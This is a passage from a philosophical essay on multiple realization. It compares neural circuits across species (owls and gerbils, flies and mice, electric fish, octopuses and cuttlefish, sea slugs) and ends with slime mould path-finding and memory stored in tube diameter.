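Researchers dispute what sets the preferred delays of the mammalian neurons. In 2002 Antje Brand and colleagues blocked inhibition in gerbils and found that the preferred delays moved towards zero. They proposed that precisely timed inhibition shifts the preferred delay away from zero, as delay lines do in the owl. But in 2013 Marcel van der Heijden and colleagues recorded the inputs to these neurons in living gerbils and found that the timing of the excitatory signals was enough to explain the preferred delays. In birds, inhibition seems mainly to keep the neurons from being overwhelmed by loud sounds.

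Owls and gerbils share the goal of locating sounds and one step of the procedure, detecting coincidences. If the population account is right, they differ in how they represent the result. This difference would satisfy the critics' four conditions, since it is part of how each animal locates sounds and is much larger than the variation among owls. It would also be a difference in procedure, so it would be a problem for the view that locating a sound is a particular set of computational steps.

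A critic's best reply is that evolution has tuned one mechanism differently in the two animals. This reply starts from a calculation published in 2004 by Nicol Harper and McAlpine, who found that the best code depends on head size and sound frequency. Two broad populations work best for small heads and low frequencies, and a spread of preferred delays works best at the high frequencies that barn owls use. At 5,000 hertz a cycle lasts only 200 microseconds, so the peaks fit within the owl's natural range of delays. The reply is unpersuasive if Brand and colleagues are right about inhibition, because the two animals would then produce their delays in different ways.

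### Contrast in horseshoe crabs and mammals

The difference between two circuits is easier to see in Weiskopf's main example, lateral inhibition. Active cells in the eye dampen their neighbours' signals, which sharpens edges. Suppose each cell's output is the light it receives minus a fifth of the light its two neighbours receive. The table shows eight cells receiving light from a surface that brightens gradually from left to right.

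| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Output | 6 | 6 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Cell 3 receives as much light as cells 1 and 2 but has a lower output, because one of its neighbours receives more light. Cell 6 has a higher output than cells 7 and 8, which receive the same light, because one of its neighbours receives less. People looking at such a gradient see a dark band at its dim end and a bright band at its bright end, known as Mach bands after the physicist Ernst Mach.

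The horseshoe crab's eye has about 1,000 units, each with a central neuron that sends its signal towards the brain. Side branches of these neurons' axons inhibit neighbouring units through what one anatomist called a "seemingly random tangle" of fibres. The neurons also inhibit themselves. In mammals, lateral inhibition begins with a separate type of cell, the horizontal cell, which links neighbouring rods and cones in a precise pattern. Electrical junctions connect the horizontal cells to one another, so they can act as a single sheet. The chemical messenger is histamine in the crab and, on Weiskopf's account, GABA in mammals.

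Weiskopf warns that lateral inhibition in the eye may not be what causes Mach bands. The inhibition may not reach far enough to explain related illusions, and people do not seem to see Mach bands at a sharp step in brightness. The simple model above predicts stronger bands at a step than on the gradient. If the light jumped straight from 10 to 16, the outputs on either side of the jump would be 4.8 and 10.8. The explanation therefore needs at least some additions.

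He falls back on the claim that lateral inhibition has different realizers, whatever its role in producing Mach bands. This claim is safer and avoids a second difficulty. The classic evidence that horseshoe crabs have Mach bands comes from recordings of their optic nerves, which show the pattern of firing but not what, if anything, the crab sees.

Weiskopf argues that the two eyes meet the critics' conditions, because they differ in many properties that have nothing to do with how each carries out inhibition. He was responding to Shapiro's principle that differences between realizers should do more than make the shared property slightly different in each case. But under the third condition, a difference that has nothing to do with inhibition is as irrelevant as the colour of a corkscrew. Histamine and GABA may also be interchangeable here, like copper and aluminium in two wires of equal resistance.

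The horizontal cells are better evidence. The crab's signal-carrying neurons inhibit one another directly, whereas mammals have these extra cells, which gather signals from many receptors and adjust them. The extra cells affect how the inhibition works, so the difference satisfies the third condition, and ordinary variation among crabs would not produce it. Weiskopf concedes that the eyes may differ less than a digital watch does from a mechanical one. He compares them to mechanical watches with different gears and springs in different arrangements, which Polger and Shapiro might well count as one kind of watch. I think the eyes differ more than that comparison suggests, for the same reason that a sheathed axon differs from a wide one.

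The species therefore share a goal and a rough procedure but use different circuits. A critic might still object that "lateral inhibition" is a loose description. Weiskopf answers that vision scientists need it. Inhibition between neighbours is enough to explain why an eye exaggerates edges at all, though explaining the exact width and strength of the effect in one species requires the details of its cells. Shapiro agrees that lateral inhibition recurs but takes this as a sign that few solutions can evolve, an argument examined in a later section.

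### Detecting motion in flies, mice and rabbits

A single light-sensitive cell can't detect which way something is moving. Borst and Groschner (2023), in *How Flies See Motion*, explain that a detector has to compare at least two neighbouring points over time. In most models, the detector delays the signal from one point and checks whether it coincides with the signal from the other. In a fruit fly, neighbouring facets of the eye point about 5 degrees apart, so an edge moving at 50 degrees per second passes from one to the next in a tenth of a second. If the detector delays the signal from the left facet by that long, the two signals arrive together when the edge moves right and a fifth of a second apart when it moves left. Multiplying the signals distinguishes the two directions because the product is large only when the signals coincide, whereas their sum over time is the same either way.

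In the fly, T4 cells detect the direction in which brightening edges move, and T5 cells do the same for darkening edges. When experimenters blocked both types, flies lost every tested response to the direction of motion. Each T4 cell receives inputs from three neighbouring points. The middle input quickly excites the cell. On the side where motion in the cell's preferred direction begins, a slow input normally inhibits the cell, and light switches this inhibition off. Light at the point on the opposite side inhibits the cell.

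The cell multiplies by changing its electrical resistance. The inhibiting input keeps the resistance low by holding membrane channels open. When an edge moves in the preferred direction, this inhibition lifts just as the excitation arrives. Voltage is current times resistance, so if the excitation supplies 2 picoamperes, a rise in resistance from 4 to 6 gigaohms increases its effect from 8 to 12 millivolts. An edge moving the other way triggers the far-side inhibition first, which cancels the excitation. T4 cells that lack the receptor for the slow input respond strongly to motion in many directions.

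Mice and rabbits detect the direction of motion using starburst amacrine cells, whose branches radiate across the retina. According to *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst amacrine cell*, each branch responds more to motion from the cell's centre towards the branch's tip than to motion the other way. The tips inhibit ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. Each ganglion cell is inhibited mainly by branches pointing in one direction, so motion in that direction silences it. Animals that lose their starburst cells also lose these direction-selective signals and the reflex that makes their eyes follow a moving scene.

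*Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision*, a 2015 review by Alexander Borst and Moritz Helmstaedter, emphasizes the similarities between the fly and mammalian circuits. Both process brightening and darkening in separate pathways, compare faster with slower signals in each pathway, and then combine the pathways in four groups of neurons. The Max Planck Society's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision* also describes the circuits as similar in type. The similarity could come from a common ancestor or have evolved independently, and Borst thinks the design may be the best that neurons can achieve (Medical Xpress, 2015).

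At this level, flies and mice share a procedure as well as a goal, but their circuits differ one level down. The fly's T4 cell combines three inputs on its own branches, and a release from inhibition boosts its response. The mouse's ganglion cell gets much of its selectivity from another cell that is already selective for direction. These differences help produce the response to direction, so the case probably satisfies the critics' conditions if "detecting the direction of motion" is the shared kind. It doesn't satisfy them if the relevant realizer is the general design that Borst and Helmstaedter describe, because both animals have that design.

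A single retina may even have two ways of detecting the direction of motion. Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, altered mice so that the branches of starburst cells no longer responded more strongly to motion in one direction. The ganglion cells still did, because excitation and inhibition from the starburst cells reached them at different times depending on the direction. In a normal retina the two mechanisms work together, so it seems better to call them parts of one realizer than two realizers. But the experiment shows that either mechanism could have evolved without the other.

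Ding, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina*, used electron microscopy to map the connections of four starburst cells in a mouse. Starburst cells inhibit one another. In the mouse, they receive this inhibition only on the inner third of each branch, whereas earlier researchers had found it near the tips in rabbits.

Eye size seems to explain the difference. A rabbit's eye is five times as wide as a mouse's, so one degree of the visual scene covers 150 micrometres of a rabbit's retina and 30 micrometres of a mouse's. The image of an object moving at 10 degrees per second therefore crosses the rabbit's retina at 1,500 micrometres per second and the mouse's at 300. In a computer model, rabbit-like wiring gave good direction selectivity above about 500 micrometres per second and got worse at lower speeds, while mouse-like wiring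 worked down to 100. Both limits correspond to about 3.3 degrees of the visual scene per second. Ding and colleagues then imaged starburst branches in real mouse retinas and confirmed that they remained selective at 100 micrometres per second.

The difference in wiring thus keeps the animals sensitive to similar speeds in the world despite the difference in their eyes. This is a biological case of Aizawa's compensatory differences, and it is more convincing than his example of wires because the wiring changes how the cells work. When Ding and colleagues blocked inhibition in mice, the starburst branches became less selective for motion confined to the area they cover. Earlier studies found no such effect in rabbits, where the branches seem to be selective without inhibition. Polger and Shapiro could still reply that mice and rabbits have the same types of cell in the same overall circuit,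 with one set of connections at a different position along the branches. I think they would be right to call this a variant of one kind of realizer, though the case is borderline.

An apparent difference between species may only reflect a failure to find the relevant cells. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* reports direction-selective cells, including starburst cells, in the macaque retina. It recounts that researchers had looked for direction-selective signals in the primate retina for decades without finding them, and had concluded that primates must compute direction in the visual cortex instead, which would have been a striking difference from mice.

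### Electric fish on two continents

Some fish in the rivers of Africa and South America generate a weak electric field around themselves and sense objects by the distortions in it. *Comparable Ages for the Independent Origins of Electrogenesis* reports that the African and South American groups descend from dissimilar ancestors that produced no electricity. Yet the African fish *Gymnarchus* and the South American *Eigenmannia* solve a shared problem in the same way.

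Each fish produces a steady wave at its own frequency, between 250 and 600 hertz. If two fish with similar frequencies meet, their signals interfere and both sense objects less well. The fish then shift their frequencies apart, which biologists call the jamming avoidance response. To shift the right way, a fish must know whether its neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than its own.

A fish cannot tell from the strength of the combined signal alone whether its neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than its own. If the fish signals at 400 hertz, the combined signal grows and fades four times a second whether the neighbour is at 404 or 396. But the interference also shifts the timing of the wave slightly. The wave runs late while its strength is growing and early while it is fading if the neighbour's frequency is higher, and the reverse if it is lower.

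Kawasaki (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Jamming Avoidance Response*, lists four rules that both fish follow:

- They do not compare the neighbour's signal with the internal pacemaker that drives their own.
- They work out which frequency is higher from how changes in strength and timing go together.
- They detect the changes in timing by comparing different parts of the body, since the neighbour's field affects some parts more than others.
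- They combine the results from the whole body, because any one part can give the wrong answer.

The evidence for the first rule came from fish whose electric organs had been silenced with a drug. The experimenters replaced the fish's signal with an artificial one at a frequency they chose, and added a second to imitate a neighbour's. The response depended only on these two signals, not on the pacemaker's activity. This was surprising in *Gymnarchus* because a related African fish sends a copy of its own electrical commands to its sensory areas.

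The two fish share a goal and an unusually detailed procedure. They compare timing in different parts of the brain, *Gymnarchus* in the hindbrain and *Eigenmannia* in the midbrain, but Kawasaki found the wiring in those parts "strikingly similar". In both fish, the neurons that compare timing receive one signal directly and another through giant cells with widely branching axons.

Keeley's *Shocking Lessons from Electric Fish* (2000) presents jamming avoidance in three genera as a concrete case of multiple realization. By Polger and Shapiro's standard, the comparison of timing is a weak example, because the known difference is mainly in location. When Kawasaki wrote, nobody knew what kind of synapses *Gymnarchus* used at this step, so a relevant difference could still exist.

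The motor pathways are a more promising case of multiple realization. *Apteronotus*, another South American electric fish, raises its discharge frequency through a brain area that *Eigenmannia* uses to lower its own. These pathways help produce the change in frequency, but critics could ask whether they work differently or merely run through different places.

Keeley's main argument does not depend on the answer. He accepts that the fish are a case of multiple realization but denies Fodor's conclusion that this makes psychology independent of neuroscience. He argues that Fodor either assumes that independence from the start or relies on premises that contradict it. For example, biologists had to study the brains of the fish to claim that they do the same thing with different brains, and had to understand the behaviour to know what a group of neurons contributes. They moved back and forth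 between the two throughout the research.

Fodor could answer that how scientists discover a procedure is separate from what the procedure explains. The four rules explain why both fish shift their frequencies correctly, and experimenters established them largely from behaviour, by controlling the signals around the fish. The explanation therefore has a modest independence from neural details. This independence does not extend to questions such as how small a timing difference a fish can detect, where the properties of its neurons matter.

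*Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* defends a view close to Keeley's, that explaining how a given brain performs a computation requires an account of that brain's mechanism, even when the same computation recurs in many different circuits. Some philosophers have argued that in such cases there is little to gain from studying each circuit. They have in mind computations like divisive normalization, which crows, monkeys and fruit flies share.

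### From sensing to memory, planning and pain

Multiple realization is easier to defend in sensory cases because physics settles what the species have in common. A delay of 73 microseconds is the same quantity for an owl as for a gerbil. With memory and planning, researchers have to decide whether two species share the same capacity, and most of the trouble starts there.

Some simple kinds of memory are just as easy to specify. The circuit that turns eye velocity into eye position in effect stores a number, because it has to keep its output steady after the eye stops or the gaze would drift. Bechtel and Shagrir report that cats, monkeys and goldfish all seem to use the same two groups of brainstem cells for horizontal eye movements, so this memory is a poor example of multiple realization, at least among vertebrates. A jay's memory of hiding a worm is much harder to specify, since researchers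 disagree about what would make it episodic.

Planning is harder to compare. Ravens and apes share a goal when they save a tool for later, but given Lind's model, it is unclear what procedure they use. Until an experiment settles this, a difference between their brains might reflect two procedures, as with owls and gerbils, or two circuits for the same procedure, as with horseshoe crabs and mammals.

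Weiskopf suggests a more direct way to generalize from the senses to the rest of the mind. Brains reuse components such as lateral inhibition in many systems, so if different circuits can realize the same component, multiple realization should be close to the norm. But a difference in a component carries over to a larger capacity only if it affects how that capacity works. Suppose that two animals sharpen edges with different circuits and pass the same sharpened image to the areas that plan their movements. Planning could then work identically in both.

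Pain has a sensory part that researchers can specify. Tissue-damaging heat is a physical quantity, so they could compare how two species detect it just as they compare motion detectors. But an animal, or a thermostat, might detect damaging heat without suffering. The sensory cases give some reason to expect that evolution has produced more than one circuit for detecting harm. They are little evidence about whether it has produced more than one way for harm to feel painful, because no physical measurement outside the animal can show when two species share that feeling.

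## What do octopuses and other invertebrates add?

Putnam assumed that octopuses feel pain. Biologists have since tested the claim, and know more about how an injured octopus behaves than about how its brain might produce pain. They have a much better understanding of the circuits behind simpler invertebrate capacities, such as remembering a shock or swimming in a steady rhythm.

### Do octopuses feel pain?

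An octopus arm pulls away from a pinch or from acid even after an experimenter has cut it off, so withdrawal does not require a brain. In one experiment on whole octopuses, all five animals with a crushed arm held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes, and three later wrapped neighbouring arms around it. *Arm injury produces long-term behavioral and neural hypersensitivity in octopus* reports that nerves in both injured and uninjured arms stayed oversensitive for at least 24 hours, but adds that this does not demonstrate a pain-like state.

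Researchers who study pain in mammals distinguish its sensory side, which registers the location and kind of damage, from its affective side, which makes it unpleasant. In 2021 the neurobiologist Robyn Crook published a test of the affective side in octopuses, using a method other researchers had developed for mammals.

Crook tested pygmy octopuses in a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped chamber at the other. Each octopus first explored the tank for 15 minutes, which showed which chamber it preferred. The next day, Crook injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of eight octopuses and, after each had recovered from light sedation, shut it in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When these octopuses could choose freely again five or six hours later, they spent less time in that chamber than before. Seven octopuses injected with salt water showed no change. Crook had given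 the injections outside the chamber, at least 15 minutes before shutting the animals in, so the octopuses had probably associated the chamber with a state that outlasted the injection.

In a second experiment, octopuses again received acid and spent 20 minutes in their preferred chamber. Crook then injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, at the same spot and put them in the other chamber. These octopuses came to prefer that other chamber. Octopuses that had received salt water instead of acid did not, so lidocaine does not seem pleasant in itself.

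Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* (2026) that the second experiment lacked a control group given acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. The tank had only two end chambers, so an octopus that avoids the one where it was in pain may spend more time in the other even if nothing pleasant happened there. The first experiment is good evidence that octopuses find the aftermath of acid aversive, but the second leaves it uncertain whether they value relief.

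Every octopus injected with the acid groomed the site with its beak for the full 20 minutes and stripped off a small patch of skin. Octopuses also groom after pinches and cuts, but researchers had not seen them strip skin after those injuries. Crook told the International Association for the Study of Pain that the behaviour presumably evolved to deal with venom, since anemones sting octopuses in the wild. If so, octopuses register the kind of harm as well as its location.

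Crook also recorded from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain. Acid triggered activity that lasted more than 30 minutes, and lidocaine quickly stopped it. But Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, note that this preparation had no central brain. The recordings show which signals leave the arm, but not what a brain does with them.

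In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell and colleagues used eight criteria to assess the evidence for sentience in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, cuttlefish, squid and nautiluses. They found that octopuses and cuttlefish each meet six criteria with high or very high confidence, squid meet five and nautiluses one. The evidence for octopuses is weakest on whether they value pain relief and whether they weigh harm against reward, as a hungry animal might accept a small shock to reach food. It also hasn't been shown that signals about injury reach the vertical lobe, the main centre for learning and memory.

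Pain may differ among cephalopods. Injured squid flee sooner from threats, but they do not tend their wounds, even when they can reach them. After an injury to one fin, nerves on the other side of the body also become oversensitive. Schnell and colleagues suggest that injury puts squid in a general state of vigilance. If they are right, the behavioural difference between this state and the localized pain that octopuses seem to have would justify kind splitting.

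Key and Brown (2018), in *Designing Brains for Pain*, deny that octopuses feel pain, citing older experiments in which researchers removed parts of the brain. An octopus can learn by touch to reject an object that brings an electric shock. Without a group of lobes called the inferior frontal system, it no longer learns this, but it still swims away from the shock, clutching the object. It can also still learn from shocks if the cue is something it sees, because visual learning depends on other lobes. Key and Brown argue that if shocks hurt, pain would have to arise separately in several parts of the brain, so a single octopus would have several realizers of pain. They think it is more likely that signals about harm adjust each circuit directly, without feeling.

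Key and Brown's argument shows that learning to avoid a shock is weak evidence of pain. But an animal can lose a way of learning and still feel pain. People with severe damage to the hippocampus still wince at a pinprick, though they may not remember it later. The octopus that flees with the object in its grip could likewise feel pain without learning from it. Key and Brown rule out a lobe that controls the arms as a source of pain, because it has no known fibres to the inferior frontal system, but this does not rule out every other possible source.

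Putnam's octopus is therefore still unproved as a case of multiple realization. Its behaviour makes pain more plausible than it was in 1967, but nobody knows which circuits would produce it. Mallatt and Feinberg noted in 2021 that researchers had found neurons that signal good or bad in vertebrates and arthropods, but had not looked for them in cephalopods. The octopus brain looks different from a mammal's, but so does a crow's, and the debate about birds showed that a visible difference does little to settle whether a mental state is multiply realized.

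### A structure for learning

The vertical lobe, near the top of the octopus brain, is a better comparison. Octopuses without it do poorly on long-term learning tasks, such as telling visual patterns apart, but can otherwise behave fairly normally. *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* reports that it has 25 million neurons, compared with about 40 million in the human hippocampus and only a few thousand in a fruit fly's mushroom bodies.

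About 1.8 million fibres carry visual information into the lobe and spread it over about 25 million small cells. These converge on about 65,000 large cells, which carry the output. Neuroscientists call this layout "fan-out fan-in". Insect mushroom bodies have it too, with many small neurons called Kenyon cells in the middle.

Spreading signals over many cells can help an animal learn. Suppose one smell activates input fibres 1 to 5 and another activates fibres 3 to 7. The smells share three of their five fibres, so changing the connections of those fibres would affect the response to both. If a middle layer has one cell for each pair of fibres, and each cell responds only when both its fibres are active, then each smell activates ten cells, but only three of them respond to both smells. The overlap falls from 60% to 30%, and the animal can learn about one smell with less effect on its response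 to the other.

Kenyon cells can combine inputs in roughly this way because a typical one in a fruit fly receives about seven. The octopus must do something different. *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025) describes 22 million small cells that each receive only one input, so none of them can respond to a pair of inputs. About 400,000 other cells gather many inputs, but they inhibit the output cells instead of exciting them. Octopuses and insects share the broad layout but not the step that makes it useful in the example. If their learning is otherwise alike, this is a good candidate for a relevant difference.

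The similarity between cephalopod brains and the hippocampus also depends on how finely they are described. *Cephalopod Brains* reports the British zoologist J. Z. Young's observation that both have grids of connections with feedback loops. *Cephalopod Behavior* says that cephalopod learning circuits evolved in a radically different way from mammalian ones but acquired similar functions. The two descriptions are compatible because Young compared the general pattern of connections, while the second account includes their detailed architecture.

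The likeness to insects may be partly inherited from a common ancestor. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that cells in the vertical lobe resemble one type of Kenyon cell in the genes they use. It also notes that some researchers have proposed a common origin for mushroom bodies and similar structures in marine worms. If the vertical lobe shares that origin, octopuses and insects did not evolve the layout entirely independently.

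### Octopuses and cuttlefish strengthen different connections

Many animals store memories partly by long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection after heavy use. Shomrat, Zarrella and colleagues (2008), in *The Octopus Vertical Lobe Modulates Short-Term Learning Rate*, tested its role in octopus memory by stimulating the vertical lobe so strongly that the connections there had little room left to strengthen. The octopuses could still learn not to attack a ball that brought a shock, but they remembered this poorly the next day.

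Cuttlefish have a vertical lobe with the same three types of neuron in the same fan-out fan-in arrangement as octopuses. But Shomrat, Graindorge and colleagues (2011), in *Alternative sites of synaptic plasticity*, found that octopuses strengthen the connections onto the small cells, where the transmitter is glutamate, while cuttlefish strengthen the connections from the small cells onto the large ones, where the transmitter is acetylcholine.

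Shomrat and colleagues argue that both networks can still perform the same computation, because the output of a small cell is proportional to its input. Suppose a signal of strength x passes through a first connection of strength w and a second of strength v. The effect on the large cell is

z = v × w × x

If x is 10, w is 0.5 and v is 0.4, then z is 2. An octopus could raise z to 4 by doubling w (0.4 × 1 × 10), and a cuttlefish could do so by doubling v (0.8 × 0.5 × 10). The results would differ if the small cell responded only to inputs above a threshold of, say, 6. Doubling w, the strength of the first connection, would raise the cell's input (w × x) from 5 to 10 and make it respond. Strengthening the second connection would leave that input at 5, so the cell would not respond however much v increased.

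The equivalence has another limit. If one small cell connects to several large cells, strengthening its input changes its effect on all of them, but strengthening one of its outputs changes its effect on only one. The cuttlefish arrangement could therefore store some patterns that the octopus arrangement could not. Behavioural tests, ideally the same ones for both species, would be needed to show whether this affects what the animals learn.

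A critic could compare the vertical lobes of octopuses and cuttlefish to Aizawa's copper and aluminium wires, because one formula covers both and only the product of v and w matters. On this view, the realizer of a memory is a stronger path from input to output, which both animals share. But if a memory is a change in particular connections, as many neuroscientists think, the two animals store it in different places, in connections that use different transmitters. This seems a better case of multiple realization than the starburst cells of mice and rabbits, because the animals differ in the change that stores the memory. The case is weakest on the first condition, because the evidence that the two networks do the same thing comes mainly from a calculation.

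Octopuses and cuttlefish inherited the vertical lobe from a common ancestor, so at least one lineage must have kept the lobe but changed where its connections strengthen. The two lineages probably separated more than 200 million years ago, so the animals are close relatives, as Shomrat and colleagues call them, only in comparison with vertebrates or insects.

### Sea slugs and lobster stomachs

Some invertebrate circuits are so small that researchers can identify the same neuron in every individual. The sea slugs *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending their bodies left and right, and they probably inherited this way of swimming. Many of the neurons that control it have counterparts in both species, but their connections and roles differ. One neuron helps generate the rhythm in *Melibe* but does not fire rhythmically when *Dendronotus* swims.

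In 2017 Akira Sakurai and Paul Katz tested whether the differences in wiring matter. They applied curare, a drug that blocks certain connections between neurons, to the brains of both species. The swimming rhythm stopped in *Dendronotus* but continued in *Melibe*. They then created artificial connections with a computer that measured the voltage of one neuron and injected the appropriate current into another. Artificial versions of the blocked connections restored the rhythm in *Dendronotus*, and so did artificial connections modelled on those of *Melibe*.

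Nobody has yet done this kind of perturbation experiment to compare number neurons in crows and monkeys. The same drug had different effects on two circuits with similar output, so the circuits produce the rhythm in different ways. The difference contributes directly to swimming and goes beyond ordinary variation within a species. If swimming were a mental capacity, the slugs would be one of the clearest cases of multiple realization in animals.

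Circuits with the same connections can also reach the same result with different settings. The simulations of a lobster's stomach circuit by Prinz, Bucher and Marder, which Weiskopf cites, show how often this can happen. The circuit's three neurons have to fire in a fixed order. The researchers used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, which differed in how easily various ions crossed their membranes. They also varied the strength of seven connections, using five values for four of them and six values for the other three. The number of possible circuits was therefore

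5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

About 4 million of these, or 20%, produced the three bursts in the right order. Of those, 452,516, or about 2% of the total, also had timing within the range the researchers had measured in real lobsters. Some of these had very different connection strengths but almost identical rhythms.

Later measurements in crabs showed that real animals vary too. The number of ion channels of a given type in the same neuron can differ severalfold between individuals. Crabs with similar rhythms at normal temperatures can also respond differently to extreme heat, which shows that their circuits differ even when their rhythms are similar.

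Polger and Shapiro could count the lobster circuits as one circuit with different settings, but this is harder to do for the sea slug circuits, which differ in their wiring. Critics can also reply to both examples that a rhythm is not a mental state. The slug's brain and the lobster's stomach circuit can produce their rhythms in a dish, with no body to move and nothing to perceive. Sinmez and colleagues make a similar point about walking, which spinal and brainstem circuits can coordinate without conscious control of each step. The lobster and slug rhythms therefore fail Polger and Shapiro's first condition as examples of a mental kind, since psychologists have no use for a category of stomach or swimming rhythms.

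Defenders can still argue that if neurons can produce a simple rhythm in so many ways, they can probably produce memory or hunger in more than one way. The simulations only partly support this, because two instances of a mental capacity have to match in many more respects than two instances of a rhythm, such as what triggers them, what errors they produce and how they affect other states. Adding requirements about timing cut the number of successful circuits by almost nine-tenths, and further requirements would presumably cut it further. But a brain has far more neurons and connections to adjust than a three-neuron circuit, so there may be many more combinations to begin with.

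### How much chemistry do animals share?

Animals with very different brains often use the same molecules. According to Sinmez and colleagues, at least 30 systems of neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons use as signals) were already present in the common ancestor of vertebrates, insects and molluscs. Bickle's case against multiple realization relied on shared chemistry of this kind in the formation of long-term memories. But animals can share a molecule without sharing the mechanism that uses it.

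The evidence on pain is mixed. Pieroni, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of molecular nociceptors in Octopus vulgaris*, searched for octopus counterparts of 74 genes that help other animals detect harm or regulate their response to it. They found counterparts for 53, including several types of channel that respond to heat, acid or pressure. They then studied nematode worms with mutations in 38 related genes and found that 19 of these genes seem to affect how worms avoid harmful stimuli such as acid.

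The 21 missing genes include those for the classical opioid receptors and the endocannabinoid receptors. Mammals' own opioids reduce pain, and morphine acts on the same receptors. Octopuses have some related receptors, so they may control pain with other molecules. This could be a relevant difference in how pain is realized in octopuses and mammals, but only if the system that reduces pain is part of what produces it. Similarly, two lamps with different dimmer switches may produce light in the same way.

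Different animals also use the same transmitters for different jobs. In vertebrates, neurons use acetylcholine to signal to the muscles that move the body, and most excitatory connections in the brain use glutamate. Insects do roughly the reverse. Identity theorists can treat this difference as they treat the metals in Aizawa's wires, unless the transmitters give the connections different properties.

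How closely animals are related predicts some of these differences poorly. In mammals, long-term potentiation often depends on a glutamate receptor called the NMDA receptor. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* reports that a sea slug and a leech also have NMDA-dependent potentiation, whereas the octopus's vertical lobe strengthens its connections without that receptor. In this respect a sea slug is more like a mouse than an octopus, although slugs and octopuses are both molluscs.

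The most extreme differences may be in comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. They have neurons, but sponges do not. In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued that comb jellies evolved neurons separately from other animals, partly because they lack many of the genes other animals need to make and detect common transmitters such as serotonin. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues reported that the neurons in one nerve net of a young comb jelly are fused into a continuous network, so signals do not have to cross synapses between them.

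The argument that neurons evolved separately in comb jellies depends partly on which animal group branched off first. If comb jellies did, either neurons evolved twice or sponges later lost them. Genetic evidence published in 2023 supported that order, but Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King concluded in 2025 that sponges branched off first, which makes a single origin easier to accept.

If neurons did evolve twice, fast signalling between cells would be a strong candidate for multiple realization at the cellular level. Comb jellies would still not be an example of a multiply realized mental state, because nobody has shown that they share a mental state with other animals. They also make their proteins from the same standard amino acids as octopuses and humans. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, would count a creature's substrate as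 substantially different if its basic chemical building blocks were unlike any yet found on Earth. No known animal meets that standard, so comparisons between animals can test whether a capacity survives changes in wiring, transmitters or cell types, but not whether it could survive a change in basic chemistry.

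## Is there cognition without neurons?

The brains of octopuses, crows and humans differ greatly, but all are made of neurons. If organisms without neurons can also learn, remember or decide, the realizers of these capacities vary far more than the brains of birds and mammals do. If they can't, biologists who credit them with learning and memory because they pass tests for these are using the words loosely.

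### A slime mould in a maze

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that lives in forest litter. It is a single cell with many nuclei, and it can spread over several square metres. Its body is a network of tubes that contract rhythmically and push fluid back and forth.

In *Intelligence* (2000), Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues reported that the mould can find the shortest path through a maze. According to BBC News, the maze covered 30 square centimetres and had four possible routes between two pieces of food. The mould withdrew from the rest of the maze until a single tube joined the two pieces by the shortest route.

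The slime mould filled every passage of the maze before it began to withdraw, whereas a rat has to choose a way at each junction. *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001) reports that the parts in dead ends shrink, and suggests that interacting rhythms within the cell may explain the result. The mould may therefore not need a record of where it has been.

A moving slime mould leaves a trail of slime. *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012) describes a task in which this record of where the mould has been would help it. When only one arm of a Y-shaped maze contained slime, 39 of 40 moulds took the clean arm. When both arms contained slime, the moulds entered either arm without preference, so slime does not simply block them.

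The researchers then put sugar behind a U-shaped barrier, so that a mould heading straight for the sugar would enter a trap. On clean agar, 23 of 24 moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours. When slime already covered the agar, so that a mould could not distinguish its own trail, only 8 of 24 did. Without the barrier, the coating made no significant difference, which suggests that it had not weakened the moulds or hidden the sugar from them.

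Reid and colleagues call the mould's slime trail an external memory. The trail carries information about the past, but the mould can use it just by avoiding slime when there is somewhere else to go. A walker who chalks every tree she passes can likewise avoid going in circles without remembering any of the trees.

### Memory in the width of tubes

Kramar and Alim (2021), in *Encoding memory in tube diameter hierarchy of living flow network*, looked inside the slime mould for a record of where it had met food. They placed food beside a network of its tubes and filmed the network. Within about 15 minutes, tubes near the food had widened, some to twice their earlier diameter, while many others had shrunk. The new pattern lasted until the mould began to move, about 45 minutes after the food arrived. In a longer recording, a ring of thick tubes still marked the spot after the mould had eaten nearly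 all the food.

The widening spread at 15 micrometres per second, the speed at which fluid carries particles through the tubes. At that speed it would cover 5 millimetres in under six minutes, whereas a small molecule would need more than a day to diffuse that far. Kramar and Alim propose that the food triggers the release of a substance that softens the tube walls and travels with the fluid. In their model, the stiffness E of a wall is

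E = E₀ − δE × c / (c₀ + c)

where E₀ is the normal stiffness, c is the concentration of the substance, c₀ is a reference concentration and δE is the most stiffness the wall can lose. They set E₀ at 10 pascals and δE at 2.5, so a concentration equal to c₀ would lower the stiffness to 8.75 pascals. They have not identified the substance, though they suspect ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy.

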